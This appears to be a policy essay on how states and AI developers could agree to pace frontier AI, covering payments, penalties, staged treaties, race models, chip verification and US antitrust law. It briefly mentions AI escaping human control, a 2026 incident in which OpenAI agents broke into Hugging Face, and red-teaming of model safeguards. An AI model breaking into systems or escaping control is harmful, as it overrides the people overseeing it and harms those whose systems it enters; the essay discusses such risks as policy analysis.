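A state paid with access to AI models worries about the same dependence on a provider that reassures the payer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists surveillance, discriminatory denial and sudden withdrawal among the risks of such dependence. The US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, so a finance minister would be unwise to value such access at its full price.

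Recipients can also turn to China. In September 2026 Xi offered the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, help with developing and applying language models, along with training courses and an open-source community, according to The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it now* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Two sides to China’s open AI proposal* likens using closed American models to renting and using open Chinese ones to owning, though the open models have higher infrastructure costs. If a country can download a good model free, access to an American one is worth only the difference in quality. A cap that held back the best models might shrink that difference and make access a weaker incentive to join.

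Giving a country access to a finished model speeds up the race less than giving it chips, at least if the country lacks the computing power to train its own model. The risk is greater if it already has the chips, because its engineers could use a strong model to help build a successor or train a rival on the model's answers.

**Safety research.** Nobody can take back a published testing method, but the giver usually has little reason to want it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some safety advances give little competitive edge, and compares sharing them to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) adds that if countries agree more closely on standards, developers have less reason to move to the country with the laxest standards. These are good reasons to share such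 research with everyone, but they also make it a poor bargaining tool, because a threat to withhold something that protects the giver is hard to believe.

**A share of the gains.** Money is the most flexible payment. A payer can stop future instalments but can't recover past ones, and the recipient could spend the money on chips. Even so, paying a state can slow a race that sharing technology would speed up. Suppose a trailing state has a 15 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and would have to spend 20 to race. Its expected gain from racing is 15 − 20 = −5, so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that doubles the trailing state's chance to 30 percent, the expected gain rises to 10 and the state enters. The leader would then have to pay it more than 10 to keep it out. Dennis and colleagues argue that a credible promise to share the gains could make losing a race less costly.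 They also cite models of AI competition in which some kinds of sharing intensify the race, and explain that shared technology could tempt a laggard to compete.

For states that host data centres, the best offer is probably rented computing for running existing models, paid for partly with money and renewed each year. It is useful to them during a pause, and they would lose it if they broke the cap. Because this would make the host states dependent on the payers, the payers could promise that only a joint body, rather than one government, may cut them off.

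### How payment goes wrong

A state that expects payment has a reason to exaggerate how much it would lose by joining. In the ten-state example, it also has a reason to wait, since founders end up with 2.75 and recruits with 9. The United States and China could make this worse by bidding against each other. Both already use AI aid to win partners, so a Gulf or Southeast Asian government could use each one's offer to seek a better one from the other. The United States and China would do better to agree on a common offer before either approaches a third state.

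Paying states for restraint can also reward them for threatening to build. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries bought carbon credits from factories in developing countries that destroyed HFC-23, a greenhouse gas produced in making a common coolant. Michael Wara, an American legal scholar, estimated in 2007 that these credits would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, for work costing less than €100 million. Some factories appear to have made extra coolant to have more gas to destroy. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

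An AI fund that paid countries according to the size of the data centres they planned to give up could encourage them to plan larger ones. The Montreal Protocol reduced this kind of danger by reserving its aid for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person, so a country that built up a large CFC industry could lose its aid. An AI fund could reduce the danger by counting only the chips a country had on a date before the negotiations began.

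The 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea had several of these problems. North Korea had announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States promised it 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. Congress disliked the deal and was slow to fund the oil, which often arrived late. In 2002 Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

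The deal did keep North Korea's plutonium plants frozen for eight years. North Korea was to receive the most valuable payment, the reactors' key nuclear parts, only after inspectors had accounted for the plutonium it had already produced. When the deal collapsed, the United States and its partners had lost the oil they had supplied and the money spent on the building site, but they had not supplied a working reactor.

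Paying after performance requires some way to measure performance. Petrakis and Xepapadeas designed a scheme for cases in which outsiders can measure the world's total pollution but not each country's share. If the total is too high, the payers reduce the money on offer, and the recipients have to prove their own emissions to one another until they find the cheats, who get nothing. Scientists detected excess CFC emissions in a similar way. In 2018 they reported that global emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China.

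AI training can't be detected by measuring the atmosphere. The closest substitute may be counting advanced chips, because a few companies make almost all of them and know how many they have sold. If members declare far fewer chips than that total, somebody is hiding some. The count would not show what the declared chips are used for, so payers would still need inspectors or reliable reports from cloud providers.

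Finally, a government may promise money that its legislature won't provide. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded that in 2023. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025. Access to computing and models is easier to promise because it needs less public money. Congress can still forbid it, though, as it might forbid offering chips in exchange for safety commitments.

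### Penalties for staying out

A penalty can close the same gap as a payment. A state would join the ten-state treaty without payment if the penalty for staying outside exceeded 2.5. The penalty would also apply to founders that left, which solves the commitment problem that payments create.

A small group usually can't impose a large penalty. Suppose each member refuses to sell AI goods and services to outsiders, and each refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.4.

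| Members already in | Cost of staying out | Payment the next state still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 2.8 | None |

The founders now pay 1.5 in total instead of 15, and the last three states join without payment. Once there are nine members, a founder would also lose by leaving, even though it would stop paying, so its promise to stay is needed only until then. The fund and the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol worked together in roughly this way. The example leaves out members' losses from refusing to trade, which would be greatest at the beginning, when most states are still outside.

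With AI, which states are members matters more than how many. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control most of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. If all five were members, exclusion would hurt outsiders from the first day. China would have to take part as well, because otherwise it could sell its own chips to outsiders, though for now it has few to spare.

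*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal from Robert Trager and colleagues in which an international organisation would certify that states enforce safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that states that join could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, while those that don't would face export controls and possibly economic sanctions. Members could even disrupt a dangerous project in a country that refused to stop it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think enforcement would have to be very strong, but they find few concrete proposals for penalties that would change a major power's behaviour.

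Penalties can also force a state into an agreement that leaves it worse off. Suppose one of the ten states gains nothing from the others' restraint, perhaps because its government does not believe in the danger. A penalty above 3.5 would make it join at a loss, giving it a strong reason to cheat and to help any rival bloc that offered to get it out of the agreement. With a payment above 3.5 instead, it would join willingly because membership would leave it better off.

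Whether an offer to a country such as Malaysia, which relies on American chips, is a payment or a penalty depends on what the country could buy before. Since the November 2026 rule, shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia have needed a licence. If Washington offered the licences in return for joining a training cap, American officials might call this a benefit, but Malaysians might see it as a threat to withhold chips they used to buy freely. A better offer would include something new, such as guaranteed supply for several years or a vote on the body that decides when to cut off a member's supply.

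## Setting the order of steps and the conditions for the next one

If the United States and China renew a host country's computing supply once a year, they never risk more than a year's supply on the host's good behaviour. Negotiators can limit the risk in safety commitments the same way, by dividing a large commitment into steps and making each one depend on the last.

### Why small steps can hold where one large step fails

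In an invented example, two states exchange restraint in rounds, with a number of units at stake in each. If both comply, each gets 2 per unit. If one cheats, it gets 3 per unit and the other loses 1 per unit. Cooperation then ends, and both get 0 in every later round. Each state values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now.

If every round has one unit at stake, a state that always complies gets 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 3. Complying is at least as good when

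2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3.

Suppose instead that the first round has 10 units at stake and every later round has 1. Complying is now worth 20 + 2δ/(1 − δ) and cheating at once is worth 30, so a state complies only if δ ≥ 5/6. A state with a δ of 0.6 would keep the small commitments but break the large one, because the large step multiplies the reward for cheating by ten without increasing what the state stands to lose afterwards.

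A state can have a low δ because it is impatient or because it doubts there will be a next round. If a government sees a 40 percent chance that an election or a crisis will end the deal anyway, its δ can't exceed 0.6, however patient it is.

Slow detection also makes compliance harder to sustain. If the other side takes two rounds to notice cheating, the cheater gets a payoff of 3 twice, and δ must be at least 0.58 even when the steps are small and equal. Negotiators should therefore wait to start a new step until enough time has passed to detect cheating in the last one.

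Small steps also reduce the benefit. Two states with a δ of 0.9 could safely begin with the large round, and each would get 38 instead of 20. They can recover part of the loss by raising the stakes over time. If the stakes grow by 50% each round, a state always has more to lose in the future, and compliance holds for any δ above 2/9 as long as the growth continues.

All of this assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both states know that it will be the tenth, neither has a selfish reason to comply in that round. Complying in the ninth then can't secure cooperation in the tenth, so neither has a selfish reason to comply in the ninth, and so on back to the first. A race for advanced AI may have a last round of this kind, because the winner may no longer need the other side's cooperation. *To regulate or not* (2019) models such a race and includes a player that takes precautions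 in the first round and then copies what its rival did in the previous one. This strategy can deter only a rival that expects enough further rounds to suffer from being copied.

People cooperate more than this reasoning predicts, partly because some keep their word to anyone who has kept theirs. In *Building Rational Cooperation* (2006), the economists James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson had pairs of people play two rounds of a similar game, varying how much of the fixed total stakes came in each round. In both their theory and their experiment, it was best to start small and leave most of the stakes for the second round. In a 2019 follow-up with Michael Kuhn, the players chose the split themselves and learned to start small.

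The payoffs above show why this works. Suppose a pair has 10 units to divide between two rounds, and one player in four will reward a partner's compliance even in the last round, while the rest are selfish. A selfish player can gain 1 extra per unit by cheating in the first round, but the cheated partner won't cooperate again. If it complies in the first round, it keeps a one in four chance of getting 3 per unit by cheating in the second. It therefore complies in the first round if that round has fewer than about 4.3 units.

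| Units in round one | Units in round two | Selfish players in round one | Average total per player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | Cheat | 3.1 |
| 4 | 6 | Comply | 11 |
| 1 | 9 | Comply | 6.5 |

The last row shows that a first step can also be too small. Everyone complies in the opening round, but that round achieves little, and the selfish players then cheat when nearly everything is at stake. An AI agreement that opened with an incident channel and left everything else to one final treaty would have a similar weakness.

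### The interim deal with Iran

In November 2013, Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on the Joint Plan of Action, which used small steps. It was to last six months while they negotiated over Iran's whole nuclear programme.

From 20 January 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and gave inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants. It had about 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, which it could have turned into weapons material fairly quickly. It promised to dilute half of this and convert the rest into an oxide, which is harder to enrich further.

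In return, Iran got access to $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue, which sanctions had frozen in foreign banks. The money came in eight instalments between 1 February and 20 July. Two instalments of $450 million each depended on inspectors confirming that Iran had diluted half of the promised material by the beginning of March and all of it by mid-April. The other six were worth $550 million each, and Iran would get the last one only after inspectors confirmed that it had kept all its commitments. The powers also suspended some lesser sanctions, including those on petrochemicals and gold. Iran kept its centrifuges, and the powers left the main sanctions on oil and banking in place until a final deal.

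If Iran had stopped diluting in February, it would have received one instalment and lost the other seven, along with its chance of a final deal. The powers could have stopped paying at any point, and Iran could have resumed enriching to 20 percent.

When the negotiators missed their July deadline, they extended the interim deal to November 2014 and then to the end of June 2015. The extensions released about $700 million a month while Iran turned some of its oxide into reactor fuel. The negotiators reached the final agreement on 14 July 2015, so the interim deal had served its purpose before the United States left the final agreement in 2018.

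The first step with Iran was planned to last six months but lasted almost 18. Before signing a first step on AI, each government should ask whether it could accept that step lasting three times as long as planned. Inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium to tell when the country had earned an instalment. Most safety commitments have no such obvious unit of measurement, so the designers of a staged AI agreement have to decide what would count as finishing a step.

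### Three staged plans for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes four stages, starting with exchanges of information and ending with a full ban. Negotiations over the ban would start in the third stage. The final treaty would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid training runs smaller than some already completed. The limit is low partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

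To enforce the ban, members would need to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and members would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with computing power equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need physical access until tamper-resistant devices on the chips could show whether the chips were training a model or running one. A sensible trigger for the ban would therefore be an inventory of chips that both Washington and Beijing trust. If they signed earlier, each would have to risk a great deal on the other's honesty, as in the round with 10 units.

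Building that trust in the devices would also take time. In *Part III* of a series on such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect governments to adopt a rough standard based on existing technology before they agree on a permanent one. Rival blocs could each supply one of a chip's two security processors, and the chip would lock if the processors gave conflicting results.

Inspectors would also take finished devices apart to look for tampering. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 5 percent chance if 50 were compromised. Testing at that rate may be good enough for a training cap, since a developer would need many chips to break it. It would not stop a thief from extracting a powerful model, because one compromised device might be enough.

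A 2025 South China Morning Post article proposed signing a treaty first and limiting AI development later. Trump and Xi would agree that no one may develop unsafe AI, but the agreement would restrict development only when models came close to posing a global threat. The world's AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge which models were safe, and governments would use their control of computing power to make developers cooperate.

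This "conditional" treaty would impose little burden if dangerous AI were decades away, so governments could sign it without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. They may also find it easier to accept limits before they know who will be ahead when the limits begin. But until then, neither side would learn much about the other's honesty, because there would be no limits to comply with. The largest obligation would then begin all at once, possibly when one state thought it was about to win the race.

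Before the conditional treaty is triggered, both governments also need tests they trust, and China is still outside the network of institutes that would run them. Even with good tests, governments might disagree about whether a model had crossed the treaty's threshold. After the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, for example, one government could have called it a global threat and another a company's accident.

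Amodei's September 2026 essay sets out two steps for developers, followed by four levels of agreement between states, starting with the one governments would find easiest to accept. The four levels are a ban on narrow and dangerous uses, testing before release, a speed limit and a pause. He considers agreement on a pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

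This order leaves open when to move from one level to the next, and the most useful trigger would be a working method of checking compliance with the next level. For testing, each government would need enough access to confirm that the other had tested the model it actually released. A speed limit would need evaluators who could check the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November. According to The New Indian Express, he concedes in his essay that developers might find ways around limits on inputs such as computing power. A pause would need roughly the same chip inventory as the ban in the four-stage treaty.

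The lowest level could begin without any of this. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* suggests that the two countries require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A company would compare each requested sequence with known pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer looked suspicious, and refuse the order if necessary. China has about 34 percent of the world's providers, so customers could get around American rules by ordering there. Screening would cost AI developers almost nothing. Each country could test the other's screening by ordering forbidden sequences and seeing whether they arrived, with a few officials on both sides knowing about the tests.

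Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and Beijing did not treat his essay as an offer of cooperation. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A plan that begins with easy agreements can still fail if one side sees the plan as part of an effort to hold it back.

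Governments do not have to choose one of the three plans, because they can ban the narrow uses now while they work on verification. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for AI research by AI models. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to pace such research through international coordination. The US and China could skip the slowest part of the four-stage plan if these tools already existed when they decided they wanted a limit.

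### Loosening the limits and leaving the agreement

A state will hesitate to accept a training cap if it can't tell how the cap will end. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and it could lapse. He then compared seven ways of deciding when to raise a training cap, rating them on accuracy (whether they show that the risk has really fallen) and sovereignty (whether a state can still change its mind).

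| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events allow a state to withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| There are no AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| The world has a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
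| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body sets the conditions later | – | – | High | Medium |

Finke judges conditions mainly by accuracy, then by sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent. Better preparation for AI is the most accurate condition, but it is hard to define. In one example he cites, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When a similar challenge was open to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

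Incidents are easier to count, but a state that wanted to keep the cap could cause some. A year with few incidents while models were restricted would also be weak evidence of what would happen without the restrictions. A joint project would let members balance safety against progress without competing, but any state whose participation was essential could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

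Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The members would then vote on the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly gets enough chips to train a frontier model. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members should be able to start again before the newcomer catches up. He cites a study of 86 international agreements, roughly 28 percent of which had shorter notice periods. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could reach the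 frontier.

The notice period also has to protect members from each other. Suppose one member could prepare a large training run in four months and another needed eight. With a four-month notice period, the faster member could give notice, prepare while the cap was still in force and start training four months before the other. A longer notice period would reduce that advantage but leave both members more exposed to an outsider. A four-month period looks reasonable only if members could restart at about the same speed or could see each other's preparations.

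The five-year term also creates a last round. Finke warns that developers who expected a fixed limit to expire would prepare for its expiry, and a member that expected no extension would have less to lose by cheating in the final months. Extending the cap automatically and letting states leave through the withdrawal clause would be safer. Some governments would object that a temporary measure had become permanent, but the agreement would have no date on which everyone expected it to end.

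### Whether AI moves too fast for steps

If Amodei is right about the damage that AI agents could do within six to 12 months, a plan that takes several years to reach its first limit is too slow. This is a good objection to long stages, but steps can follow each other quickly. The instalments in the Iran deal were never more than about five weeks apart. The negotiations over the final terms took much longer, and the interim limits stayed in place throughout.

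Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to take the largest step first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows without an agreement with China.

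A pause of this kind does not depend on China keeping a promise, and it would show more about American intentions than another statement would. But Washington would have little time to get something in return. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a Chinese company would catch up after about six months if only the United States paused. The two governments might agree on an interim limit in that time, though the Iran negotiators needed three times as long to turn their interim limit into a final deal. Lifland's order is most attractive if the verification work begins before the pause.

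A shifting lead is a harder problem than a lack of time. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon showed that two states may fight even though both would prefer a bargain, if one expects to grow much stronger than the other. The rising state can't guarantee that it won't demand better terms later, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. The leader in AI could refuse a first step for the same reason, since the follower's promises would be worth little once the follower had caught up.

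Suppose AI brings benefits of 100 this year and 100 next year. A leader that races now has a 70 percent chance of winning both years' benefits but loses 20 by racing, so it expects a net gain of 120. If it accepts a deal for this year instead, the follower can offer it at most 100. Next year, the leader can count only on what it would get by racing then.

If the leader's chance of winning has fallen to 50 percent by that time, racing for next year's benefits is worth 50 − 20 = 30. Adding this year's 100 gives 130, so the follower can offer a deal worth accepting. If the chance has fallen to 30 percent, the total is only 110, and no offer for this year can stop the leader from racing now. Below the cut-off of 40 percent, the leader refuses whether or not the follower is honest about this year's deal.

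Fearon's problem depends on how much the lead changes during each step. If the two states renegotiate every three months instead of every year, the lead shifts less between negotiations, but the shifts still add up. Frequent talks cannot keep a sequence going if the leading state expects to end up much weaker than it began.

The steps themselves can speed up or slow down the shift. A first step that gave China a large supply of chips would help it catch up before it had accepted any limit. A cap on computing power could also erode the lead, because the leader would have to stop at the cap while the follower kept growing until it got there. A waiting period of the same length in both countries would change the lead less. Incident reports and DNA screening should hardly affect the lead, so Fearon's argument gives Washington no reason to delay them.

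### When staging helps in a race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which reduces both states' payoffs by *C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that fears losing control enough will pause.

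If both states do the same thing, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Let *s* = 0.85 be the chance that a winner that raced keeps control, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. The follower pauses alongside a pausing leader if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

It pauses even if the leader races if

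*C* ≥ *sW*(*e*^(*B*) − 1)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The leader's conditions are the same, with 1 − *P* in place of *P*. The table applies these formulas with σ = 0.2, so a lead of 0.2 gives the leader a 73 percent chance of winning when both states do the same thing. Each number in the table is the lowest cost of losing control at which a state would pause.

| Situation | Leader, if rival pauses | Leader, if rival races | Follower, if rival pauses | Follower, if rival races |
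| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lead, loser gets nothing | 0.76 | 2.16 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Lead of 0.2, loser gets nothing | 0 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 3.63 |
| Lead of 0.2, loser gets 0.3 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 2.24 |

With no lead and a cost of 0.5, both states race whatever the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. At a cost of 1, each will pause if it expects the other to, which they call Trust. At a cost of 3, both pause without needing assurance, which they call Safe Harmony.

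In the second row, a cost of 1 leads to Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

Staging is most useful in Trust, where both states already want to pause together. A few small steps that both can check may be enough to convince each state that the other will do its part. In Safe Harmony, the states do not need an exchange, so parallel steps like those Sheehan proposes would be enough.

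In Preemption, a state that chose only once would break even a well-verified promise to pause. States might still keep to small steps if they met repeatedly, as in the first example, but the race model leaves this out because each state makes a single choice. Roussel and colleagues mention a version with many moves as an extension, and suggest that a state might pause until it valued further safety work less than getting ahead of its rival.

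Conditional steps work poorly in Subversion because the leader prefers to pause whatever the follower does, so it can't credibly threaten to resume racing if the follower breaks its promise. The early steps instead have to make the follower want to pause. In the third row, the leader guarantees the loser a payoff of 0.3, and at a cost of 1 the follower now pauses too. A share of the gains could have this effect if the follower believed it would receive it, but Fearon's argument applies to the winner's promises as well.

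The New Indian Express calls Amodei's essay a "Subversion document" because he expects China to keep racing and relies on export controls to stop it from catching up. In the model, export controls that widened the lead would make the follower more eager to race. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.4, the cost at which the follower would join a pause would rise from 1.57 to 2.10, but its chance of overtaking a pausing leader would fall from about 44 percent to 22 percent. Controls could therefore make China's racing less dangerous but an agreement to stop it harder to reach.

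Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the real costs, and some of their statements suggest a difficult starting point. Trump said in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Both remarks imply a *W* close to 1. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, reports that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement but think a sudden takeoff is still far away. He adds that policymakers seem to agree, and worry more about political and social risks than about losing control of AI. A Chinese government that thinks this way has little reason to join an American pause.

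Under the model, Washington therefore has a reason to begin with incident reports and joint testing, even though little is at stake in either. Beijing could conclude from them that losing control of AI would do more harm than it now believes, or Washington could conclude that it has overestimated the danger. Cyberattacks would be a good subject for the first exchange because cybersecurity is, according to Chan, one of the few large-scale AI risks that Beijing has begun to take seriously.

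## What changes when the parties are companies

If two American companies agree to slow AI development, their customers can sue them for breaking competition law, but nobody can bring that claim against two states that make the same agreement. In September 2026, four subscribers accused four developers of making such an agreement. Developers can begin some commitments sooner than governments can, but they have to do without several of the tools that states use to reach agreement.

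### How a company differs from a state

A company can't make a treaty, but it can sign a contract that courts will enforce. If a developer promises an outside evaluator two years of access to its models and ends it after one, it may have to pay damages or restore access. A developer can therefore make a large promise early, without first building trust through small steps. But a contract between rivals to slow down is probably illegal, in which case courts won't enforce it.

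Developers also have shareholders, who lose more when their company slows down alone. In June 2026, days after filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Both conditions matter to investors. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic had already dropped a promise to delay dangerous research on its own even if it lacked a significant lead. Shareholders thus push a developer to favour joint restraint over slowing down alone, even though competition law makes joint restraint risky and slowing down alone is legal.

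Someone can also buy a company or hire away its staff. The start-up Inflection AI made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight months later, Microsoft hired most of its employees and licensed its models. Microsoft had made the same commitments, so little changed, but another buyer could have acquired the staff and technology without taking on the commitments. A contract can require any buyer of the company or its models to take on its obligations, though it can't keep employees from leaving. Developers should settle these terms before they accept any limit costly enough to make a takeover attractive.

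Companies can also move between countries. A country's law on training may not apply to a data centre abroad, but a developer's promise can cover its data centres everywhere. Such promises are most useful early on, when many host countries have not yet joined any agreement.

A government can stop a company from keeping a promise. Anthropic, for example, could not have kept a promise to let foreign testers use the two models that the US government restricted in June 2026. A developer can usually slow its own training without asking anyone, but it should get its government's permission before promising foreigners access.

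Finally, anyone with enough money can start a new developer. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it had a model near the frontier within two years. Suppose a newcomer would need *g* months at full speed to reach today's frontier, and the companies that signed an agreement slow to a fraction *r* of full speed. The newcomer catches up after

*g*/(1 − *r*) months.

If a newcomer outside the agreement starts 18 months behind and works at full speed, it catches up in 36 months when the signers go at half speed and in 24 months when they go at a quarter. Signers of a stricter agreement therefore have less time to bring in newcomers or persuade a government to limit them.

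### Sharing safety information and agreeing to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. But a developer may slow down as much as it likes on its own, even after seeing a rival do so. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains the two ways courts judge agreements between competitors.

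Courts treat price fixing, market sharing and bare limits on output as illegal in themselves, or "per se". The plaintiff does not have to prove that the agreement harmed the market, and good motives are no defence. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that lawyers in Washington, D.C. had acted illegally by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though the lawyers argued that better pay would improve the defendants' representation.

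Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Even under the rule of reason, developers would struggle to defend a joint slowdown. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

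A developer could argue that a safer model is a better product, a benefit the courts do recognise. This argument works for faults that harm the customer, such as an agent deleting her files, but it works badly for a catastrophe that would harm everyone, because preventing one protects people who never bought the product. American courts may therefore not be allowed to weigh the strongest reason for pacing, which is to prevent such a catastrophe.

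Earlier antitrust cases about slowing technology are not encouraging either. In 1969 the US government sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Their engineers had been meeting to discuss legitimate technical questions. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be delaying a danger rather than a remedy, which is a large moral difference, but they would still be agreeing to limit technical development.

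Sharing information about threats is much safer under competition law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce that law, said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, they meant technical details such as the signs of an attack, not prices, costs or business plans. AI developers could share information about model flaws, incidents and defences in much the same way.

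No court has yet ruled on such agreements between AI developers, but the existing law suggests roughly the following.

| What the rivals agree to do | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Warn each other about attacks, flaws and incidents | Usually lawful |
| Develop safety tests together | Rule of reason, usually lawful |
| Write a standard that each may adopt or ignore | Rule of reason |
| Release no model until it passes a common test | Disputed |
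| Limit training, computing power or release dates | Possibly illegal outright, and hard to defend otherwise |

Amodei's proposed "capability checkpoints" belong in the fourth row. They would require a model that showed some dangerous ability to pass certain safety checks before its developer continued. If the checks take three weeks, a three-week wait looks like part of the testing, but a fixed six-month wait would look more like an agreement to slow down.

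The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some antitrust protection. Courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government risk paying only actual damages instead of triple damages. But the act generally does not cover an agreement that stops members from doing other research of their own, as a pacing agreement would.

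### The lawsuit over pacing

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in San Francisco. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that they want to represent all individual Americans who have bought subscriptions since 12 September. Amodei published his call for pacing that day.

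The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance, as in a contract among the four companies. Musk shared the essay about an hour after it appeared, commenting "Dario is right", according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support that day. Stan points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses and do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

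The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request to the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Two days after the request, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs call this proof of intent. A developer that wants to know whether a conversation is legal should therefore ask the government before inviting its rivals to take part.

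"Dario is right" is a weak acceptance because it does not commit SpaceXAI to slow down by any amount or by any date. To get to trial, the plaintiffs have to allege facts that suggest an agreement rather than a shared opinion. Lehane's statement may help them more if the companies discussed pace during those weeks.

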